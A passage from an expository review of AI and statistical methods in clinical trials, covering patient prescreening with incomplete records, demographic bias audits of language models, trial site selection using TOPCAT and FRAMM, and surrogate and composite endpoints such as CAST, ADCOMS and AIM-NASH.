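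To produce that report, someone has to check patients whom the system did not flag. Suppose the 1,000 eligible patients are spread evenly among 10,000 people, half with full records and half with thin ones. A random check of 500 unflagged people in each group would find about 6 eligible patients with full records and 21 with thin ones. Staff would have to phone the patient or ask another hospital, because the missing information isn't in the chart. Most of the screening studies that Yin and colleagues reviewed used manual review or a similar clinical standard as the right answer, so a patient whom the reviewers also missed would not count as a miss.

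The ranking can make things worse. Suppose staff need 10 minutes to confirm a flagged patient with a full record and 30 minutes for one with a thin record. A system that maximizes eligible patients per hour will put the full records first. In 75 hours, staff will then check all 450 patients with full records and none of the patients with thin records, who make up 40% of the list.

One remedy is to ask staff for the missing information. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* describes a system that labels incomplete cases ambiguous, emails the investigator for the missing facts and then reclassifies the patient. Its developers have tested it only on synthetic cases. A sponsor would also have to accept the extra work for staff, which counts against the system if the objective is to minimize staff time.

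### Tests for demographic bias

Researchers usually test a language model for bias by changing one detail about a patient and checking whether the answer changes. Most recent medical tests of this kind concern triage, which is deciding how urgently an emergency patient needs care. Triage resembles trial matching in that both involve reading a patient's notes and deciding who gets attention first.

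In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave five models 9,346 pairs of emergency cases that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. The urgency level changed in 9.9% of pairs for the most consistent model, GPT-4.1-Nano, and in 43.8% for the least consistent, Nemotron-3-Super. When Nemotron's ratings differed, it rated the female and male versions less urgent almost equally often. More worryingly, DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the female version less urgent about twice as often as the male version. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced all five models' agreement with human triage and made four of them less consistent.

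Hiding the patient's name, age and gender worked much better for one model, Gemini-3-Flash. The share of pairs in which it changed its answer fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, which is about how often it changes its answer when given the same case twice. Hiding these details is harder in trial matching, because many trials have age limits and some admit only one sex. Ordinary software could check age and sex first, then pass the rest of the record to the language model.

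Audits disagree about which patient details bias language models. According to *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), Omar and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases and found medically unjustified differences by race, housing and income. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an audit that used patients' actual outcomes to decide which changes were harmful. The audit found harmful changes from homelessness, age, substance use and psychiatric history, but not from race, language or insurance. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* tested three newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on dental X-rays. Race and sex labels changed some recommendations in all three, but the largest effect on any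 graded scale was less than 6% of the width of one category.

Evidence on trial matching itself is scarcer and older. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Risk of Health Inequity Exacerbated by Large Language Models*, added social and demographic details to patient descriptions and scored how well each model ranked trials. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, scored 67.7% for patients described as Native American and 72.6% for those described as Asian. GPT-4's scores varied less, from 71.0% to 74.1% across racial groups.

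The team then trained Llama to ignore these details, and its scores for every racial group were close to 70%. But its score for patients described as disabled fell from 79.1% to 59.9%. After the same training, a second small model, Mistral, had its score for low-income patients fall from 73.4% to 56.7%. A developer who checked only race and sex would have missed both drops and judged the training a success.

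None of these tests can detect the thin-record problem, because the two versions of each patient's record differ only in the changed detail and so have the same gaps.

### Patients whom staff miss

The best argument for automating screening is that the few busy people who usually do it read only some of the charts and miss many patients. Fang and colleagues tested TrialGPT 2.0 on 27 cases that came before a cancer board at the University of Illinois between February and July 2026. The board's usual process found a suitable trial for 11 patients. The model found trials for 10 more, and clinicians made the final choice in every case. The study didn't track whether anyone enrolled.

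The system also missed options that clinicians found. In one case it excluded a patient from a trial because of earlier chemotherapy. The clinicians knew that the chemotherapy was for a different suspected cancer, so the lung tumour was effectively untreated.

Morrison and colleagues suggest that screening every patient for many trials could bring in more of the older, rural and minority patients whom cancer trials tend to underrepresent. The worked example supports part of this. Suppose staff without AI have time to read a random 30% of the charts. In those charts, they recognize 90% of the eligible patients with full records and 80% of those with thin ones, so they find 135 patients with full records and 120 with thin ones. The AI system finds 300 patients with thin records, two and a half times as many as staff do, even though it is worse than staff at reading those records.

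But a single trial has limited places. If it takes 100 people and everyone is equally likely to accept, 47 of them will have thin records under manual screening, compared with 40 under the AI list. Automation gives these patients more chances overall, if there are enough trials to take them, but makes each trial a little less representative.

A sponsor can avoid that trade-off by inviting all 300 thin-record patients and 300 of the 450 with full records. The list is evenly split and still more than twice as long as the one staff would have produced alone. At the checking times above, producing it takes 200 hours and yields 3 eligible patients per hour, compared with 6 when only full records are checked. A system told to maximize eligible patients per hour will therefore never choose the balanced list unless someone adds balance as a constraint.

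## Choosing countries and sites

Software that searches health records can find patients only at hospitals that take part in the trial. Sponsors choose those hospitals beforehand, often from a long list in several countries. They have good reason to want fast ones, since each day of delay in drug development costs about $40,000, according to an estimate cited in *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*.

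EMA's list of AI uses, mentioned in the first section, includes a model that predicts which sites will enrol fastest. Another entry, from 2024, describes tools that look for the sites most likely to recruit patients. Neither entry mentions whether the patients resemble the target population or whether the sites produce reliable data.

### From enrolment records to a list of sites

A site-selection model predicts how many patients each site would enrol in a new trial. It uses a description of the trial and data about each site. Records of past trials show how many patients the site enrolled and how quickly. Insurance claims show how many people with the disease its doctors treat, and investigator records give the doctors' specialties and experience.

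The simplest way to use the predictions is to rank the sites and take the top 50, but these may not make the best set. Two hospitals in the same city may both rank highly because they are counting on the same patients. Opening times matter too. A site that enrols two patients a month but takes nine months to open will contribute six patients in the first year, while a site that enrols one a month and opens in two months will contribute 10. A sponsor can instead have an optimizer search for the set of sites within a budget that has the shortest predicted time to full enrolment.

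The predictions are still rough. *FRAMM* (Theodorou, Glass and colleagues, 2023) tested several models on trials that had already enrolled patients, with each model picking 5 sites out of 20. The best model's sites enrolled 49% as many patients as the five sites that enrolled the most, and randomly picked sites enrolled 38% as many.

These models learn mostly from sites that earlier sponsors chose, which creates a feedback loop. Suppose two clinics could each enrol six patients a month. One has taken part in several trials, so the model predicts close to six. The other has never been in a trial, so the model predicts the average for similar clinics, say three. The sponsor picks the first clinic, which adds another good result to its record. The second clinic still has no record, so nobody discovers that the model underestimated it.

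In the data behind FRAMM, when a trial had too few sites for the test, the researchers filled the list with random sites and recorded each one as having enrolled nobody. The data therefore don't distinguish a site that no sponsor had invited from one that tried to enroll patients and failed.

Staff who have run ten trials probably make fewer mistakes than beginners, but experienced sites are not spread evenly. *Geographic proximity to cardiovascular clinical trial sites* (2024) found that the median distance to such a site in the United States was 4.5 km for urban residents and 24.2 km for rural ones. The choice of sites may also affect who gets a drug after approval, according to the American College of Cardiology's *HF Collaboratory Study Finds Increased Clinical Trial Diversity Could Help Close Gaps* (2024). The study's investigators urge sponsors to pick sites in regions where diverse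 populations live.

A sponsor can weaken the loop by reserving some places for sites with no record. If 5 of 50 sites are new and enrol at half the usual rate, the trial enrols only 5% more slowly, and the next model has data on five more sites.

### TOPCAT

TOPCAT, a heart failure trial that began enrolling in 2006, is a precedent from before sponsors used AI to choose countries and sites. It tested spironolactone, an old diuretic, in people whose hearts pump normally but fill poorly. This kind of heart failure is hard to diagnose because breathlessness and tiredness have many other causes. To qualify, patients needed either a hospital stay for heart failure in the past year or a high level of BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. The trial randomized 3,445 patients at 233 sites in six countries. Its primary outcome combined cardiovascular deaths, cardiac arrests that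 patients survived, and hospital stays for heart failure.

The TOPCAT trial started behind schedule. Sites in Russia and Georgia supplied most of the early patients, according to *Detection and Management of Geographic Disparities in the TOPCAT Trial*. Most of these patients qualified through a hospital stay, because BNP tests were not available in those countries at first. By the end, 45 sites in the two countries had enrolled 1,678 patients, and 188 sites in the Americas had enrolled 1,767.

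| | Americas | Russia and Georgia |
|---|---|---|
| Patients per site | 9 | 37 |
| Events per 100 patient-years on placebo | 12.6 | 2.3 |
| Patients with an event, per site | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Hazard ratio on spironolactone (95% confidence interval) | 0.82 (0.69 to 0.98) | 1.10 (0.79 to 1.51) |
| High potassium, spironolactone v placebo | 25% v 9% | 12% v 9% |

The average site in Russia and Georgia enrolled four times as many patients as the average American site and followed them for longer, but recorded only slightly more events. Because a trial's power depends on the number of events, each patient in Russia and Georgia added much less information, on average, than an American patient.

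Many of the patients in Russia and Georgia may not have had heart failure, or only a mild form. Their death rate was close to that of the general population. In the Americas, patients who qualified through a hospital stay had nearly twice the event rate of those who qualified through BNP, but in Russia and Georgia the two groups had the same low rate. BNP results that became available there later in the trial also suggested mild heart failure or none.

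Some patients weren't taking the drug either. Spironolactone normally raises potassium, but it barely did so in patients from Russia and Georgia. In *Spironolactone Metabolites in TOPCAT* (2017), de Denus, O'Meara and colleagues tested participants' blood for canrenone, which the body makes from spironolactone. They could not detect it in 30% of participants from Russia, compared with 3% from the United States and Canada. The medical news site MDedge gives the counts as 20 of 66 and 2 of 76, so the Russian figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. O'Meara concluded that patients in Russia used less of the drug than they reported, and that the same was probably true in Georgia.

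Skipped pills can't explain the whole difference between the regions. If the true hazard ratio is 0.82 and 30% of patients never take the drug, the observed ratio should be about 0.87, not 1.10. The rest could be due to chance or to the enrollment of patients who didn't have heart failure. Many patients in Russia and Georgia must also have been taking the drug, because about as many there as in the Americas stopped treatment over breast tenderness, a hormonal side effect of spironolactone.

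The trial's data and safety monitoring board, an independent committee that sees results while a trial is running, could see the differences from its first look. It recommended enrolling relatively more patients in North America, but Russia and Georgia still supplied 49% of all patients. In its later account, summarized in the American College of Cardiology's *Geographic Disparities* (2016), the board said it had not specifically told the trial's steering committee the event rates by country and suggested that doing so might have led to earlier action. It also advised against letting one or two regions dominate recruitment.

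Enrolment speed is a risky proxy for site quality because a site can enrol quickly either by being good at finding patients or by admitting people who don't have the disease. TOPCAT illustrates the risk but doesn't establish how often fast sites cause problems. A model trained on TOPCAT's enrolment counts would rate the sites in Russia and Georgia about four times as highly as the American ones and recommend them for the next heart failure trial.

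### The dispute over spironolactone

TOPCAT's overall hazard ratio was 0.89, with a confidence interval from 0.77 to 1.04, so the trial did not show that spironolactone works. Some of its investigators think the data from patients in the Americas give a better estimate of the drug's effect. But picking the favourable half of a trial after seeing the results is risky, and the formal test for a difference between the regions was not significant (p = 0.12).

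The international guideline ICH E17 covers this situation. *Evaluation of Consistency of Treatment Response Across Regions* applies it to LEADER, a cardiovascular trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide, and concludes that a global result holds for every region unless there are plausible and meaningful differences. In LEADER the differing result came from North America, and one possible reason was that US patients had less exposure to the drug. Explanations for regional differences usually rest on the outcomes alone, but TOPCAT also has the canrenone tests, which make a real difference more plausible there than in most trials.

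A newer trial, SPIRIT-HF, has weakened the case for spironolactone. It randomized 730 patients at 56 centres in four European countries. Over two years, there were 12.7 heart failure hospitalizations or cardiovascular deaths per 100 patient-years on spironolactone and 10.8 on placebo, which was not a significant difference (American College of Cardiology, *Study Finds No Significant Benefit of Spironolactone in HFpEF or HFmrEF*, 2026). Patients on the drug also had significantly more hospital stays overall. When the investigators pooled SPIRIT-HF with TOPCAT's patients from the Americas, spironolactone had no significant effect.

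SPIRIT-HF enrolled fewer than half the planned number of patients, as AJMC's *SPIRIT-HF Shows No Significant Difference in HF Events With Spironolactone* (2026) reports, and just over half of those assigned to spironolactone stopped taking it early. A registry-based trial of the same drug, with 2,400 participants according to UNC's *SPIRRIT-HFpEF*, may give a firmer answer. The benefit in the Americas could be real or due to chance, and TOPCAT might have settled the question if half of its patients had not come from sites with doubtful data.

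### What unreliable fast sites cost

Suppose a drug improves symptoms by 4 points on average, on a scale where patients' scores have a standard deviation of 20. A trial needs about 392 patients per arm to have 80% power. If half the patients come from fast sites, where 30% of those assigned to the drug never take it, the average difference at those sites is 2.8 points and the difference across the whole trial is 3.4.

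The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so the trial needs about (4 / 3.4)² = 1.38 times as many patients, or about 543 per arm. If the sponsor doesn't know about the skipped pills and enrolls only 392 per arm, the trial's power falls to about 66%.

The fast sites may still be worth including. If the slow sites enrol 30 patients a month and the fast sites another 30, the larger trial fills in 18 months, whereas the slow sites alone would take 26 months to enrol the original 784. But if more than about 59% of patients at the fast sites never take the drug, the trial has a better chance of detecting the effect without those sites, even with half as many patients. An optimizer could calculate this from a forecast of adherence at each site, but doing so would not improve its score if its objective is months to full enrolment.

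### Placing vaccine trials by epidemic forecast

A vaccine trial's statistical power depends on how many participants catch the disease, so a site in a town with no outbreak adds almost no power, however many people it enrols. In 2020 Johnson & Johnson used epidemic forecasts from a team at MIT to help choose locations for its phase 3 COVID-19 vaccine trial.

Suppose a vaccine trial has 15,000 people in each arm, the vaccine prevents 60% of cases, and the analysis needs 150 cases. The trial takes about seven months to reach 150 cases if 0.1% of unvaccinated people at the chosen sites fall ill each month, but only about six weeks if 0.5% do.

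This is a much better objective than fast enrolment, because the model predicts the events the trial needs. It also partly avoids the feedback loop, since a forecast based on local case counts can favour a town whose clinics have never run a trial. The sponsor still needs to compare results between countries, because people in the worst-hit places may have unusually high exposure, or the virus there may differ.

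### FRAMM and demographic diversity

FRAMM adds a second goal to enrolment. Its developers, one of whom worked at the trial company IQVIA, trained it on 4,392 trials from 2016 to 2021 and a pool of 33,323 sites. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many choices and adjusts itself according to a score:

score = enrolment + λ × diversity

The enrolment term is the share of a trial's patients who came from the chosen sites, minus the share who came from the others. The diversity term is the entropy of the participants' racial mix, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of each of six groups. It is 0 when everyone belongs to one group and reaches its maximum of 1.79 when the six groups are the same size. The sponsor sets λ, the weight on diversity.

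Sites with larger minority populations are more likely to lack some of the data that FRAMM uses. FRAMM can score a site from whatever data is available, so an incomplete record doesn't rule the site out.

At similar enrolment, FRAMM's selections scored up to 9% higher on diversity than those of another fairness method. Theodorou and colleagues also report that Black enrolment rose by up to 27% and Asian enrolment by up to 60% compared with a model that considered only enrolment. Their example of a multiple sclerosis trial with 20 possible sites shows the trade-off.

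| Five sites chosen by | Patients enrolled | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment-only model | 58 | 56% | 18% | 16% |
| FRAMM | 61 | 46% | 26% | 16% |
| Perfect knowledge of enrolment | 86 | 62% | 18% | 9% |

FRAMM did better than the enrolment-only model on both goals, but only because that model had missed most of the sites that recruited best. The sites FRAMM chose enrolled 29% fewer patients than the five sites that actually enrolled the most. The developers argue that setting a minimum share for each group would work worse, because it would cap enrolment. To match FRAMM's share of White patients, the enrolment-only model's sites would have had to turn away at least 18% of their participants.

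The diversity figures appear to describe each site's patients rather than the people who joined the trial. One Alabama site enrolled seven people but is listed as 95.2% White and 0.4% Black, which is impossible for a group of seven. FRAMM therefore assumes that participants mirror the site's patients. If staff at a diverse hospital invite mostly White patients, the score will overstate the trial's diversity.

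Entropy is also a questionable target. The great majority of Americans with sickle cell disease are Black, so a representative US trial of a sickle cell drug would score close to zero on entropy. A better measure would be how much the participants differ from the target population, including in age and other illnesses, which FRAMM's diversity term ignores.

The researchers evaluated FRAMM on past trials and simulated missing data by deleting it at random. The evaluation therefore doesn't show how well FRAMM performs when missing data is concentrated at sites that serve minority patients, which was the problem the developers set out to solve.

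### Warning signs at a site

Even a fast and diverse set of sites can return bad data, so sponsors need to keep checking once the trial is running. The event rate is a good first check because staff can monitor it across both arms combined without learning who is on the drug. At TOPCAT's rate in the Americas, 400 patients followed for six months would have about 23 events. At its rate in Russia and Georgia, they would have about 5, and chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large. A single site with 20 patients would average only about one event in that time even at the Americas rate, so the absence of events there is weak evidence of a problem.

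Low event rates can have innocent causes. *International geographic variation in event rates in trials of heart failure* (2015) found regional differences in other trials too, and suggested that countries may differ in how they diagnose the disease, which patients they enrol and how readily they admit people to hospital. But it found few regional differences in death rates, so a low death rate is more worrying than a low rate of hospital admissions. In TOPCAT, there were 7.1 deaths per 100 patient-years in the Americas and 2.1 in Russia and Georgia. Patients in Russia and Georgia were younger, but the gap seems too large for age to explain fully.

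Reported adherence can mislead a sponsor choosing sites. Eight months into treatment, 22% of TOPCAT's patients in the Americas had reportedly stopped their pills, compared with 7% in Russia and Georgia. A sponsor that ranked sites by these reports would have preferred Russia and Georgia, where patients were probably taking less of the drug. The doses were more informative. In the Americas, patients on spironolactone took a lower average dose than those on placebo (21.7 mg against 25.9 mg), as expected if doctors were responding to side effects. In Russia and Georgia, the two averages were almost the same.

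A blood test is more reliable than a pill count, and a small sample can be enough. Suppose a laboratory tests ten people assigned to the drug and raises an alarm if two or more have no trace of it. The alarm will go off about 85% of the time if 30% of patients aren't taking the drug, and about 3% of the time if only 3% aren't. The laboratory can send its results to the monitoring board so that the trial staff stay blinded.

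A low rate of reported side effects can also be a warning, though reporting habits vary. *Comparing recruitment, retention, and safety reporting among geographic regions* found that in the placebo arms of one Alzheimer's trial programme, sites in North America reported 0.52 side effects per participant per month, compared with 0.31 in Eastern Europe and Russia and 0.14 in Japan. The regions didn't differ in side effects severe enough to make people stop treatment. A sponsor that recruits mainly in low-reporting countries may therefore catch serious side effects but underestimate mild ones.

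Protocol deviations include admitting an ineligible patient and missing a scheduled test. A high number suggests careless work. A busy site that reports none also deserves a visit, because its staff may not be recording them.

Measurements can also be too uniform. If systolic blood pressure normally has a standard deviation of about 15 across patients, a site whose 30 patients have a standard deviation of 5 is almost certainly not reporting ordinary measurements. TOPCAT had a milder oddity in Russia and Georgia, where the lower quartile and the median of diastolic blood pressure were both 80, so at least about a quarter of patients had a recorded value of exactly 80. Staff may have been rounding, and the figure is not evidence that anyone invented data.

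A test that wrongly flags 5% of good sites would flag about 12 of 233 sites even if all of them were good, so a flag should lead to a visit rather than automatic exclusion. Sponsors could use the findings from these visits to train the next site-selection model. If that model predicted how many patients with a confirmed diagnosis would take the drug, rather than how many would enrol, a site could no longer rank highly on enrolment speed alone.

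## Choosing and measuring endpoints

Even at well-chosen sites, a trial can mislead if its endpoint is a poor stand-in for what patients care about. AI can choose among existing endpoints, for example by predicting which one would allow the smallest trial. It can also build a composite endpoint, which combines several measurements into a single score, by optimizing the weight on each. Or it can measure an endpoint that people have already chosen, using biopsy images, videos or wearable sensors.

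Developers can check a measuring tool against experts' readings of the same images. Validating a chosen or newly built endpoint is harder, because developers must test whether drugs that improve it also help patients.

### CAST

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and several drugs suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them saved lives. By March 1989 its investigators had tried the drugs in 2,309 patients and randomized the 1,727 whose extra beats the drugs suppressed.

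NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports the final death counts for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of 10 months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), or one extra death for about every 21 people treated. Arrhythmias, which the drugs should have prevented, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Fainting, heart failure and other nonfatal problems were about equally common in both arms, so they did not reveal the higher risk of death.

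A drug had already suppressed the arrhythmias of everyone in CAST, so a trial with suppression as its endpoint would have been counted a success. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a similar case, a smaller, earlier trial of another antiarrhythmic, lorcainide. At week six, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients still available for testing had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. By then 9 of the 48 patients assigned to lorcainide had died, against 1 of 47 on placebo. The investigators concluded that lorcainide was an effective antiarrhythmic and noted that they had not designed the trial to study survival.

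People chose these endpoints without any AI, but an optimizer told to minimize sample size would have made the same choice. By the formula from the group A example, a trial needs about 27 patients per arm to detect a difference in arrhythmias as large as lorcainide's. It would need about 6,100 per arm to detect a one-quarter reduction in deaths from the rate in CAST's placebo arm.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's result to heart conditions that the trial didn't study. Evidence in favour of a surrogate can also be extended too far, because a marker that works for one disease or type of drug may fail for another.

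### How to validate a surrogate

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions under which a surrogate can replace the true outcome in a trial. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the true outcome, and the two must be associated. The most demanding condition is that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect. With T for the true outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment arm, this means:

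P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

In other words, among patients with the same surrogate result, those on the drug and those on placebo must have the same chance of the true outcome. The drugs in CAST did not meet this condition. They suppressed the extra beats, so if the beats had explained the whole effect, patients on the drugs would have died less often. Instead, they died 2.4 times as often as patients on placebo, and the investigators could not explain why.

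Prentice's last condition is very hard to confirm, because a trial that finds no remaining difference may be too small to detect one. Statisticians therefore also assess trial-level surrogacy by collecting many randomized trials and checking whether the drugs' effects on the surrogate predict their effects on the true outcome. Here are invented results for a blood marker in two diseases, with five trials per disease.

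| Fall in the marker on the drug | Change in deaths, disease A | Change in deaths, disease B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −4% | −15% |
| 20% | −9% | +5% |
| 30% | −11% | −10% |
| 40% | −17% | +8% |
| 50% | −19% | −3% |

In disease A, drugs' effects on the marker explain 98% of the variation in their effects on deaths (R² = 0.98). A new drug that lowers the marker by 35% should cut deaths by about 14%. In disease B, the R² is 0.19, so the marker is nearly useless for judging a drug. Yet in both diseases, patients with low levels of the marker may live longer than those with high levels.

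This is another example of causal Goodhart. A model trained on patient records could have learned, correctly, that extra heartbeats predict death, but only trials could show what happens when a drug suppresses them. For most diseases, there are few trials to learn from. A drug with a new mechanism may also not follow a pattern that held for all the older drugs.

### ADCOMS, a composite built for sensitivity

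People in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease get worse slowly, and standard scales barely register a year of decline. *ADCOMS* (Wang, Logovinsky and colleagues, 2016) combines items from three existing scales into a more sensitive score, the Alzheimer's Disease Composite Score. The three scales are the CDR-SB and the ADAS-cog, both used in the AMARANTH trial, and the MMSE, a short bedside test. Nine of the twelve researchers worked for the drug company Eisai.

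They pooled data on 1,160 people with mild cognitive impairment, all untreated or on placebo, and modelled the time since each person's first visit as a weighted sum of changes in the items:

time elapsed = w₁ × change in item 1 + w₂ × change in item 2 + …

Items that worsen steadily over time get large weights. Many items overlap, which makes ordinary regression weights unstable, so the team used partial least squares, which finds groups of items that are correlated with each other and with time. It then dropped the items that contributed least, leaving twelve: four from the ADAS-cog, two from the MMSE and all six from the CDR-SB. This is conventional statistics, but a machine-learning system would probably be given the same objective and could search far more items.

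The table gives the number of participants per arm that a one-year trial would need to detect a 25% slowing of decline with 80% power.

| Endpoint | All with mild cognitive impairment | Those with signs of amyloid in spinal fluid |
|---|---|---|
| ADCOMS | 1,431 | 396 |
| CDR-SB | 2,016 | 485 |
| MMSE | 5,156 | 1,084 |
| ADAS-cog | 6,549 | 1,957 |

(The paper's text gives 2,507 for the ADAS-cog in the amyloid group, but 1,957 agrees with the standard formula.)

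The saving is 78% against the ADAS-cog but 29% against the CDR-SB, the best of the existing scales. In people with amyloid, whom a trial of an anti-amyloid drug would enrol, the saving against the CDR-SB falls to 18%. ADCOMS was 11% more sensitive than the CDR-SB in that group, with a confidence interval from −2% to 26%, so it may not have been better. Wang and colleagues calculated these figures from the data they had used to build ADCOMS, and lowered its sensitivity by about 5% to correct for this. They also report that ADCOMS performed better than the other measures in a separate group of 105 placebo patients.

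It is less clear whether ADCOMS detects helpful drugs. Wang and colleagues re-analysed a trial of the Alzheimer's drug donepezil in people with mild cognitive impairment. After a year, ADCOMS showed a significant benefit (p = 0.019), while the CDR-SB did not (p = 0.107). But the trial's original 2005 report found no significant effect on its main outcome, progression to Alzheimer's disease over three years. ADCOMS may have detected a real but temporary relief of symptoms, which has some value to patients but is not what the sponsor of a disease-slowing drug wants to show.

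The size of an ADCOMS effect is also hard to interpret. The scale runs from 0 to 1.97, and the average patient worsened by 0.06 in a year, so a 25% slowing is a difference of 0.015. *Assessing the clinical meaningfulness of the Alzheimer's Disease Composite Score* (2022) proposed 0.05 as the threshold for a meaningful change in mild cognitive impairment. Such thresholds usually describe a change in one patient, so they don't translate directly into a difference between group averages. Even so, a large enough trial could detect a difference that few patients or families would notice.

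### What critics and regulators made of it

Schneider and Goldberg (2020), in *Composite cognitive and functional measures for early stage Alzheimer's disease trials*, reviewed a dozen composites and found that few had been independently tested before they were used in trials, which they call "validation by fire". ADCOMS includes three nearly identical measures of orientation (knowing the date and place), and partial least squares does not remove such duplicates. Based on the published weights, those three items make up about 29% of the maximum score. Schneider and Goldberg also see no reason for a drug to act mainly on the abilities that decline fastest, and suspect a composite could dilute a real effect on memory.

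One proposal is an inexpensive test in which researchers randomize untreated people to be assessed with either the new composite or an established scale, then follow both groups. This would show how the composite behaves without risking a drug trial on it, but not whether it responds to treatment.

The phase 2 trial of Eisai's drug lecanemab used ADCOMS as its endpoint (MHRA, *PAR Leqembi 100 mg/ml concentrate for solution for infusion*) and missed its clinical target (Pink Sheet, *Leqembi Phase II Missed Clinical Endpoint*). Schneider and Goldberg report that, in the trial's data, ADCOMS differed only trivially from the CDR-SB and the ADAS-cog in sensitivity to decline. Lecanemab's main trial used the CDR-SB as its main measure, according to the EMA.

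Regulators have accepted composites in principle. According to Schneider and Goldberg, FDA's draft guidance allowed a single outcome combining cognition and function in the stage before dementia, with the CDR-SB as its only example. EMA also suggested a composite of cognition and function but didn't name one. *Clinical Trial Endpoints and Their Clinical Meaningfulness* notes that FDA's guidance no longer recommends specific endpoints but still stresses the link between cognition and daily function.

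The method has spread anyway. *Safety, tolerability, and efficacy estimate of evoked gamma oscillation* describes a trial that used a composite as its primary efficacy endpoint for mild and moderate Alzheimer's disease, again with elapsed time as the target. *Development and Validation of SCACOMS* applied the approach to spinocerebellar ataxia, an inherited disease that damages coordination. Its developers had two sources of patient data, so they could build the score on one and check it on the other.

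### Recall and daily function

A composite with two items shows what optimizing for sensitivity can cost. Suppose that over a year the average untreated patient's recall declines by 0.5 and daily function by 0.2. The changes in the two items are uncorrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1 across patients. If w₁ is the weight on recall and w₂ the weight on function, the optimizer maximizes the ratio of the mean decline to its standard deviation:

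(0.5w₁ + 0.2w₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²)

The best weights are proportional to the declines, so recall gets 0.5/0.7, or 71%, and function gets 29%, down from 50% under equal weights. This raises the ratio from 0.49 to 0.54. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of this ratio, so if the drug slows both declines by the same proportion, the optimized composite needs about 15% fewer patients.

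The table shows how many patients per arm the trial needs for 80% power, depending on what the drug does.

| Effect of the drug | Optimized weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Slows both declines by 25% | 865 | 1,024 |
| Slows only recall decline by 25% | 1,164 | 2,007 |
| Slows only functional decline by 25% | 45,472 | 12,544 |

A sponsor that plans for the first row will enrol 865 patients per arm. If the drug improves recall but not daily function, the trial still has a 67% chance of a positive result, compared with 52% for a trial with equal weights and 1,024 patients per arm. Neither composite is safe, because a gain in recall can produce a positive result without any gain in function, and optimizing the weights makes this problem worse.

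The gap between the two declines is realistic. *Characterizing Clinical Progression in Cognitively Unimpaired Older Individuals with Brain Amyloid* followed older people with brain amyloid for 240 weeks. They worsened by 0.51 points on the cognitive parts of the CDR and by 0.17 points on the parts that measure daily function. At that stage of the disease, an optimizer would be statistically justified in giving function almost no weight.

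ADCOMS did not have this problem, perhaps because its developers started with people who already had symptoms. Of its twelve items, the CDR-SB item on community affairs has the largest weight, and the three items on daily life make up about 38% of the scale by maximum score. Schneider and Goldberg describe another group that used a computer search to find the combination of tests most sensitive to decline in nearly 1,100 people, and also required the combination to cover the relevant areas of cognition. A sponsor could do the same for function by setting a minimum weight. In the worked example, keeping the weight on function at 50% adds 159 patients per arm. The sponsor could also report the effect on each item separately, which requires no extra patients.

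### AIM-NASH and the scoring of liver biopsies

AI's clearest regulatory successes have come from measuring endpoints. MASH, formerly called NASH, is a liver disease in which fat causes inflammation and scarring (fibrosis). Trials of MASH drugs often use biopsies, which pathologists grade for fat, inflammation, ballooned (swollen) cells and fibrosis. Pathologists often disagree on these grades. AIM-NASH, a tool from the company PathAI, proposes grades that a pathologist then reviews.

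More accurate grading can make a trial much smaller without changing its endpoint. Suppose 30% of patients truly respond to a drug and 15% to placebo. If pathologists recognize 80% of responders and wrongly count 15% of non-responders as responders, the trial needs about 340 patients per arm. If AI improves these rates to 90% and 8%, the trial needs about 198 per arm, so fewer people have to undergo biopsies.

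EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes the main validation study, which used 1,501 biopsy cases from three companies' drug trials. Two expert pathologists scored each case to set the reference grade, and a third settled disagreements. Other pathologists then graded the cases, some with the AI tool, AIM-NASH, and some without. The study measured agreement with the reference by weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily and is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. A separate study tested whether AIM-NASH gave the same grade when three sites scanned the same 150 cases.

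| Feature | Kappa without AI | Kappa with AI | Agreement between two pathologists | AIM-NASH's agreement across scanning sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.677 | 70.3% | 85.6% |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 45.3% | 84.7% |
| Ballooned cells | 0.414 | 0.563 | 55.6% | 91.2% |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.653 | 61.5% | 86.8% |

AIM-NASH was clearly more consistent than people on every feature. It brought pathologists closer to the expert panel on inflammation and ballooning but made almost no difference on fat and fibrosis. Separating little or no fibrosis from more advanced stages went somewhat worse with AI (0.497) than without it (0.539), and EMA notes that this comparison missed its margin. AIM-NASH also placed more patients in the middle stages that trials usually recruit from, including some who didn't belong there.

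EMA's committee adopted the opinion in February 2025. It allows sponsors to use AIM-NASH in phase 2 and 3 MASH trials to enrol patients and evaluate outcomes. The tool assists a single central pathologist, who accepts or rejects each grade. Sponsors must use one model of scanner and the current locked version of the software. They must document any later changes, and a major change might require a new qualification. FDA (2025) qualified AIM-NASH in December, the first time it had qualified an AI tool for drug development. Qualification is separate from drug approval.

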